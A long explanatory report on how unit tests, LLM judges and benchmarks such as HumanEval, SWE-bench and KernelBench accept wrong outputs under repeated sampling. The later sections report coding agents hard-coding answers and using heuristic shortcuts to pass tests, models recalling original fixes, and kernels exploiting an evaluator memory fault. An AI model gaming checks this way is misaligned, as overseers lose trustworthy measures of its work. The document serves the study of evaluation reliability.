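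Best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score regardless of what goes on inside the model, so it can still select outputs that exploit the evaluator's errors. The model's training can change how often such outputs appear among the candidates. If half of the candidates exploit a loophole, the best of two will do so 75% of the time. If one in a thousand does, it takes about 1,400 candidates to reach 75%.

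## Short programming problems: unit tests and repeated sampling

The calculations so far have assumed error rates for the evaluator, but researchers have measured them for short programming problems. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected answer. Many of these problems have a small original set of tests and a much larger set that other researchers added later, so researchers can select a program with the small set and check the choice with the large one.

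### How a few tests came to define "correct"

Much of this work uses two collections of problems from 2021. HumanEval has 164 problems, each asking for one Python function, and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 simple tasks. A program counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the problem. Each problem has few tests, on average 9.6 in HumanEval and 3.0 in MBPP, according to *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025).

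With so few tests, incorrect solutions can pass. One HumanEval problem is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted every number to an integer, so it would return 2 for 2.5. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another problem is to sort number words, and Code Llama 7B's solution passed even though it drops duplicates and would turn "three one three" into "one three".

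In 2023 a project called EvalPlus published extended versions of both collections. HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original, and MBPP+ has about 109. The extended evaluation also has a time limit, so a program can fail for being too slow. On a problem that asks for a sequence of numbers separated by spaces, one program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones because it took too long on large inputs.

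Larger suites still contain debatable choices. One MBPP task is to find the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list, and the extended tests fail a program that returns the absolute difference. Another is to return all words of at least four characters. GPT-3.5's program failed because it split the text at spaces and returned "long." with the full stop attached. The extended suites also had bugs. Stroebl and colleagues removed 14 tasks from HumanEval+ and 57 from MBPP+ before using them. In 28 of the MBPP+ tasks, every program that had passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because the code that compared answers broke on very large numbers.

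### Resampling against the original tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether a weak model could match a strong one if it kept trying until a program passed. They used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests only to check the selected programs. For HumanEval+, they had at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed. For MBPP+, they had 50 per task from each model. If they had used the original tests for both selection and checking, every selected program would have counted as correct and the errors would have gone undetected.

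With unlimited attempts, accuracy depends on the share of accepted programs that are correct, the ceiling derived in the previous section. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share increased nearly linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match it however many times they were resampled against those tests.

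Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The estimates are less certain for the weakest models, because when a model never passes a task's tests, there are no accepted programs to check for correctness. Command Light had many such tasks, even after 1,000 attempts at each.

### Putting a price on a wrong program

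A developer needs to know more than the ceiling to decide when to stop, because a wrong program that passes may do harm, while finding no program only leaves the work undone. To compare the two outcomes, Stroebl and colleagues used the scale described earlier, on which a correct program scores 1 and a false positive subtracts between 0 and 8, and they counted a task with no accepted program as 0. They shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the average score for each limit on the number of attempts, with no penalty for computing time.

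The best limit was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier explains this.

They also describe this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them on 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following:

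| Attempt | Chance that a program accepted at this attempt is correct | Attempt is worthwhile if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.62 |
| Much later | 37% | 0.60 |

Someone who thinks a wrong program does half as much harm as a correct one does good should keep generating programs until one passes the tests. Someone who thinks the harm equals the good should allow two attempts, and someone who thinks the harm is ten times the good shouldn't use this model with these tests at all.

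Leaving out the penalty is still a judgement about how bad a bug is. Earlier work on repeated sampling had in effect set the penalty to zero, which treats using a buggy program as no worse than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know the right figure for any real use. Using a single figure for a whole benchmark is also a simplification, since the same mistake could be trivial in a throwaway script and expensive in a payroll system.

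The best limit on attempts was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when the penalty was small, because their false-positive rate rose much more slowly with the number of attempts. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this slower rise. GPT-4o gained little from resampling at any penalty, because it solved most of the tasks it could solve almost immediately. Newer models would presumably gain even less on problems this easy, although the same trade-off would return on harder ones.

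### False positives are also harder to read

To measure readability, which HumanEval's tests don't cover, Stroebl and colleagues added one of four style instructions to the prompt: use camelCase names, use snake_case names, keep lines and functions short, or comment on every line. They generated 50 programs per task for each instruction. For every model and instruction, programs that passed only the original tests followed the instruction less often than programs that also passed the extended tests.

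Part of the link may come from the tasks themselves, since a model that does poorly on a problem might also format its code poorly. Whatever the cause, the link makes false positives more harmful, because the programs that most need checking for errors are also harder to read and check.

### Do stronger models fool the tests more often?

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (October 2026) seems to contradict the finding about weak models. It reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass the original HumanEval tests more often, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this rate was 0.97. The paper used the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so a difference in data can't explain the disagreement.

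The two studies measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the share of passing programs that are wrong, and the later study calculated the share of wrong programs that pass. One can fall while the other rises. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and each writes 1,000 programs. With the two pass rates above, the results would be:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
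|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 31 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The findings are therefore compatible, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* misleadingly describes its own as a replication of the earlier one, even though the earlier correlation runs in the opposite direction. A developer who switches to a stronger model can expect accepted programs to be more reliable, but the tests will catch a smaller share of the new model's mistakes. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs tend to fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's tend to fail on cases that nobody tested. An error rate measured with the old model no longer applies, and the study recommends measuring it again whenever the generator changes.

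Evaluators that give a numerical score can sometimes be adjusted for this by resetting the pass mark, which a pass/fail test suite doesn't have. The same study used 19 reward models (models trained to score outputs) to compare wrong answers to mathematics problems from two sizes of Llama 3.1. At a fixed pass mark, the larger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's with 16 of the 19 reward models. When the pass mark was reset so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, which is what chance would produce.

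### Asking more judges

When there are no tests, developers often ask language models to judge the answers. Taking a majority vote among several judges can make selection worse, as the invented example in the previous section showed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured this effect with eight LLM judges, on two sets of questions about mathematics and science rather than programming.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the judges often made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers. The relative increase was larger for wrong answers, at 5.2% against 2.6%. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable on any task where this happens, which was 61% of the tasks.

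The practical harm was small. Averaged over tasks, the share of accepted answers that were correct barely changed, and the system's success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra judgements mostly wasted money. They helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where wrong answers passed less often and the success rate rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question. The value of another judge depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes, which a developer can find out only by checking some of their verdicts against known answers.

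### Tests written by models

Most programming tasks outside a benchmark don't come with tests, so a language model may write them. Ficek and colleagues studied how well such tests identify the best program. For each problem in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they collected five programs that passed different shares of the existing tests, from all of them down to few or none. A model then wrote ten new tests from the problem description, and the researchers checked whether these tests ranked the best program first.

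On the HumanEval+ problems, tests written by Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right program first 56% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 88% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. A random choice would be right 20% of the time. On the MBPP+ problems, o3-mini's rate was 80%. More tests helped some models. With 25 tests instead of 5, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 78% to nearly 92% on HumanEval+, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B levelled off at about 82%.

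These figures probably overstate how well the tests work. The researchers chose programs whose quality was spread out as evenly as possible, and they got some of the bad ones by asking GPT-4o to make mistakes such as ignoring the last element of a list. In a batch from a strong model, the best wrong program might fail only one rare case, and ten tests could distinguish it from a correct program only if one of them covered that case.

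Every model in the study wrote noticeably worse tests when it was shown a program along with the problem. The models tended to write tests that agreed with the program, even though the prompt warned that it might be wrong. This matters for coding agents, which often write the tests after the code. Such tests can repeat a misunderstanding of the task that is already in the code, and the incorrect program then passes. Model-written tests can also contain wrong expected answers, which make correct programs fail.

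### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests written by people, or generated from such tests, also reject correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. This raised the share of problems that Gemma-2B, a small model, solved in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, from 0.02% to 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, 250 attempts raised another model's score from 15.9% to 56%. The accuracy of these figures depends on the tests, and the paper describes two ways the tests were faulty.

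The first was inconsistency. For 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, running the tests again on the same program could give a different result. Sometimes even the reference solution failed. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort the items would pass on some runs and fail on others. Repeated sampling makes lucky passes more likely. If a faulty program passes on one run in 20, and a model submits 20 programs with that fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Requiring several passes in a row would prevent most of these lucky passes. Brown and colleagues got similar overall results when they left out the inconsistent problems.

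Rerunning the tests doesn't remove the second fault, which is in CodeContests. This collection came from the developers of AlphaCode, a 2022 system for competitive programming, and many of its tests are automatic variations on existing ones. Brown and colleagues say that this more thorough testing reduced false positives compared with an older collection, APPS. But when they ran the tests on solutions that CodeContests lists as correct, some of those solutions failed on 35 of the 122 problems they could check. Some problems have several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Some generated inputs also break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description promises a positive number. Correct programs may handle these inputs differently, and any that don't print the expected output fail.

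False negatives do the most harm when there is no second attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that an agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues. When an LLM judge had to approve each result first, the agent resolved only 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. More attempts would help unless the tests reject every correct solution, and Stroebl and colleagues consider it unclear whether tests do this in practice.

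### Ambiguous tasks and cheating

The tests for at least one contest problem reject nearly every correct program. Given N, a program must print any pair of positive integers (A, M) for which N is the smallest positive n such that Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1). A program written without seeing the tests has almost no chance of printing that pair, so the practical way to pass is to copy it from them.

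*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied how often coding agents cheat when they can. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave each agent a folder containing the task, most of the tests and the script that runs them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem without telling the agent. They called nine problems ambiguous because the tests either accepted only one of several right answers or contradicted the task description.

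| Agent (model) | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 (0%) | 2 (22.2%) |

In total, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs on ambiguous problems and in 4 of 435 runs on clear ones. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to rank the agents, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. It suggests that a faulty evaluator can cause some of the behaviour that people blame on the model.

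Not all of this is clearly cheating. An agent that solves the problem as described and then adds a special case to pass a mistaken test has arguably helped its user, and Gabor and colleagues accept that such behaviour could be benign. They also compare their results with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests deliberately contradict the task. On ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. One explanation they offer is that a model may be more willing to hard-code a correct but arbitrary answer than a wrong one.

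On the clear problems, Claude Code submitted what the researchers call heuristic solutions in 20.7% of its runs, a milder shortcut than hard-coding and a more common one. One program searched every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess, stated in a comment, that most of the large test cases had that answer. Such a program exploits the choice of test inputs without copying specific answers, and a second set of tests drawn from the same source may have the same weakness. Three of these heuristic solutions also passed the held-back tests.

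The hidden tests also raised false alarms. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these had cheated and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. GPT-5, judging the finished code, did better on the clear problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. That result is based on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating by Codex and Claude Code, and people reviewed the programs that some check had flagged but only a sample of the rest.

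## Repairs to real software: the SWE-bench tests and the maintainers' verdict

Much of programming is changing existing software. A repair has to fix a fault without breaking anything else, and the easiest way to check this is to run the project's own test suite. Programmers write these suites to check changes that they and their colleagues also read and discuss, but an automatic search that keeps whatever passes relies on the tests alone.

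### GenProg and the patches that deleted features

GenProg, an automatic repair system, had this problem years before language models could write patches. It used a form of evolutionary search, in which it deleted, inserted and swapped statements in a faulty program, ran the project's tests on each variant, and built the next generation from the variants that passed the most tests. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of the field, records ten runs per bug, each with 40 programs and at most ten generations, or up to about 4,000 candidates per bug. The tests looked ample, numbering over 10,000 according to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*.

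In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded and rechecked the patches behind this result.

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Pass the tests when run properly | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Faults in the test scripts for two programs account for all 304 patches that should have failed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code and ignored its output, which let through 137 bad patches. The other 167 were patches to the programming language PHP. Its test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran the script on the patched version. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

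The other 105 incorrect patches did pass the tests. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 passing patches amounted to a single deletion or a single inserted command that made a function return or the program exit early. Typically, only the failing test used the buggy feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without making any others fail. After one such repair, the compression program gzip could no longer decompress ordinary files.

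To see how much GenProg's search contributed, the researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, and 3 of those bugs were fixed correctly. GenProg found passing patches for 18 and fixed 2 correctly. Kali also correctly fixed both of those 2 bugs, since deletion is sometimes the right repair.

Better tests did not help GenProg repair more bugs. Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts, added a test to expose each bad patch, and repeated the runs that had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them incorrect, and after two more tests were added it produced none. A later system could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's edits could have produced only 3 of those patches. In the earlier formula for resampling, p / (p + q), the chance p of a correct patch was therefore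 zero for most of the bugs, so any patch the tests accepted for them had to be a false positive, which stricter tests could only reject.

An earlier study had found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches simply removed code. The study tested how well developers could maintain the patches without establishing whether the patches were correct, so it could not guard against this error.

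### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, applies the same kind of evaluator to language models. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub. A programmer had resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The benchmark includes only pull requests that the project's maintainers merged and that changed the project's tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

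The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the model writes a patch, the evaluator runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the patch breaks something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

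Most of these tests were not meant to judge other people's solutions. The new tests came with a particular fix, so they could call its functions by name or check for its exact output. Maintainers and contributors had often discussed the change at length, and some of what they agreed on may appear in neither the issue nor the tests. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version of the benchmark, also runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain cite earlier work in which some accepted patches failed tests elsewhere in the project.

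OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove the worst problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. Brand and Denain estimated that between 5% and 10% of these were still flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of them invalid. The same rate among all 85 would mean about 30 bad problems, or 6% of the benchmark. The upper estimate of 10% also allows for flaws in problems that only one or two of the systems solved.

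### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a much higher rate of flaws, but for a selected group: the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

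In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow: they required implementation details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, had to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation` from the original programmer's fix, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't cover. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

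OpenAI drew the audited problems from o3's failures, which limits what the 59.4% can show. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the audit does not show how many of the other 362 are flawed. Tests that wrongly reject good patches make problems hard to pass, so many will turn up among o3's failures. The audit was poorly suited to finding false positives, because a test that lets bad patches through makes a problem easy, and o3 may have passed it every time. OpenAI's summary also attributes all 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, while its detailed account includes faulty problem descriptions.

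Even 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate, although they deliberately judged problems strictly. Epoch AI, which published their review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still gives the old estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also drawn from projects' histories. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

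For this audit, an automatic filter examined every task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the project's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers assessed each task and formed a view before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

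The July audit found many of the same faults as February's, such as tests that enforce unstated details and descriptions that leave out a requirement. Some descriptions pointed the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. The July audit also looked for tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%. People may be better than current agents at noticing what a test suite leaves out, or they may have been stricter, since they found more faults overall.

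Models can pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on broken tasks. Lax tests were the main complaint for about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks with some other main fault, such as a hidden requirement. A model might meet a hidden requirement by following the project's conventions, by luck, or because it had seen the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

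OpenAI conducted both audits, and it has an interest in how people judge its models on these benchmarks. Brand and Denain's smaller inspection of SWE-bench Verified confirms that some tests are unfair, but not how many. The July audit has weaker outside support. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken*, by Faros AI, reports that Faros AI's LLM judge gave high scores to some patches that failed the benchmark's tests. However, Faros AI was promoting that judge and says that some of the disagreements were the judge's errors.

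### What an over-strict test selects for

An over-strict test lowers scores and also favours candidates that happen to match the original fix. In the issue about type hints, for example, suppose one patch in 50 includes a function called `get_annotation`. If good and bad patches are equally likely to include it, requiring it divides both p and q by 50. The accepted patches are then as reliable as before, but they take about 50 times as many attempts to find.

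Patches that match the original are not a random sample, though, because a model may remember the original. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and it included the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so its test shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

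This could change which model a developer chooses. Suppose that 16 of 100 problems have tests that only a copy of the original fix can pass. Model A can resolve 80% of the issues but has memorized none of the original fixes, so it passes 80% of the other 84 problems and scores about 67. Model B can resolve only 75% of the issues but has memorized the original fixes for 8 of the 16, so it scores 63 + 8 = 71. Model B ranks first, although it would be the worse choice for a private project whose code was not in its training data.

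Tests that are too wide select for patches that do more than the user asked. In the SymPy example, the patch that passes also fixes two issues the user didn't mention. That did no harm in SymPy, whose maintainers wanted all three fixes, but people who ask for a small repair often want a small change they can review quickly. If developers trained a model with such tests, they could reward it for making unrequested changes.

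### What maintainers would merge

A natural stricter standard for SWE-bench is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 of the 500 problems, by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, so the other 31 appear to be a separate group that had failed them.

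The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were at the time, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR treated that 68% as the highest rate any author could expect and divided every acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get a corrected score of 50%. On average, the corrected scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

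The correction is reasonable but rough. It assumes that a good AI patch has the same 68% chance of acceptance as a patch that people had already revised until a maintainer approved it. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The models do worse with maintainers than with the tests at either end of that range.

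Some of the rejected patches could have been fixed. METR asked the maintainers to rate each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. Even when METR counted any passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' corrected scores were only about half their test scores.

Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to resolve the issue or having bugs, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. These reasons correspond to different errors in the evaluator. The tests are supposed to detect patches that don't work, but they missed some. They don't measure quality at all, so passing a patch that works but is badly written is an error of omission. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet,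 but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker in quality than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers found about 40% of the passing patches acceptable, or nearly 60% after the correction. For anyone who generates patches until one passes, that share might well fall with more attempts, as it did in the earlier example that mixed easy and hard tasks.

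The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their results reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's. METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests across successive models. It considers this only weak evidence, and the difference was much smaller among models that were the best available when they came out.

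METR cautions that the gap doesn't show the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches or guessed which ones came from AI. But METR also made it easier for the models' patches to be accepted, by removing stray debugging files and telling the maintainers not to expect new tests. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones might do better.

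METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found flaws in most of the problems it audited. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI asked whether a problem was unfair, while METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good. A patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair. METR's sample was also small and not properly random, so the true rate could be much higher.

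### Security flaws in patches that pass

METR's list of reasons had no separate category for security. A maintainer who noticed a vulnerability would probably have recorded it as a bug, so the study can't show how many of the passing patches were unsafe. The clearest evidence on that point comes from Wu and colleagues, who found, as mentioned in the first section, that at least 65% of the programs that passed functional tests failed security tests. Their tasks came from real vulnerabilities, so the share is probably lower for ordinary repairs.

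If an evaluator has no security test, generating more candidates helps a developer find a working program, but does not make that program more likely to be safe. Adding a security test would help only if the model sometimes writes a safe version, and a model that handles a risk incorrectly may repeat the mistake in every candidate.

Selection can also favour the unsafe program, as it did with GenProg. One of the libtiff bugs was an incorrect check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it. The check stopped the program on a valid image. One test included such an image, but no test included an image that the check should reject. GenProg's patches removed the check, which brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code of their choice. Deleting the check was much easier than correcting it, and both changes would have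 earned the same score. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in another program, where the patches removed an overcautious check against buffer overflow, which allowed the overflow. In either case, one test with an input that the program must reject would have ruled out the deletion.

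## GPU kernels: when speed is the score

Every patch that passes a test suite gets the same result, so a bad patch that wrongly passes ranks no higher than a good one. When programs are scored on speed, one that skips the required computation but still passes the correctness check will rank above every correct program, because it finishes sooner.

Developers of AI systems have this problem with GPU kernels. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a program that performs one operation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. Training or using a large model requires running kernels many times, so a faster kernel saves computing time.

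### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well language models write kernels. It has 270 problems, according to *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026): 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, 50 complete model architectures and 20 harder tasks its developers consider aspirational. Each problem comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the language model must write kernels that do the same job faster.

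The evaluator runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares the numbers they produce. If the outputs agree closely enough, it divides the reference program's running time by the candidate's to get the speed-up. The main measure, for a chosen speed-up p, is

fast_p = (problems with a correct kernel whose speed-up exceeds p) / (all problems).

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports correct kernels that were faster than PyTorch for 47 of 50 complete architectures, a fast₁ score of 94%. A kernel that is 1% faster counts as much towards that score as one that is ten times faster, so the paper also reports average speed-ups.

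A high score shows that a kernel is useful only if several assumptions hold.

| | The score assumes that | This fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the sample inputs resemble the ones users will have | the kernel is right only for the sizes or values in the test |
| Tolerance | small numerical differences do no harm | the kernel uses less precise arithmetic, and its errors grow on larger inputs |
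| Timing | the clock covers all of the kernel's work and little else | work continues outside the timed period, or fixed costs take up most of it |
| Isolation | the candidate cannot reuse or change anything that belongs to the evaluator | the evaluator finds its own reference answer where the candidate's should be |

Some tolerance is unavoidable because computers round their results, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can produce results that differ in the last digits. But a looser tolerance lets faster, less accurate kernels pass, so whoever sets the tolerance has to decide how much accuracy users would give up for speed.

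### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its GPUs. The company claimed speed-ups of up to 10 to 100 times over PyTorch's own kernels, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). With the original paper, Lange and his colleagues at Sakana published the best kernels and a dataset of all the kernels the system had found, which they called verified.

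Other people could therefore run the kernels, and a reader who tested them discovered a way the system could "cheat". Sakana thanked the reader in a statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page reproduces and Hackster quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. A memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as reuse of the reference program's memory. The evaluator confirmed that the memory it checked held a correct answer, but not that the kernel had put it there.

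Sakana said the system could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, made its evaluator stricter and promised to revise the paper. Its website now presents the work as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), with a new benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

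The statement said only that the fault affected "a number of cases", so it doesn't show how much of the claimed gain was real. Even a few such kernels could have produced the most impressive results, because a large search tends to select kernels that exploit a loophole, however rare they are.

### Faster alone but not in training

KernelBench times a kernel by itself, but users run it inside a model. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how often a gain found by timing the kernel alone is missing when it runs inside a model. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops agents for optimising code.

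The researchers had agents work on 43 KernelBench tasks for 100 steps each. At every step, an agent edited the code, ran a public test and chose which versions to develop further. The public test measured the kernel's speed-up in isolation. A private test, which the agents never saw, measured how fast a complete model trained when it used the kernel. The researchers did the same with ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of optimisation contests on tasks such as scheduling and packing. There, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set.

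The public score improved without any private improvement in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench. These figures include runs in which the agents also had to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. In ordinary runs, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%. All three models had high rates on KernelBench, from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Although GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate, it had the widest average gap between public and private gains.

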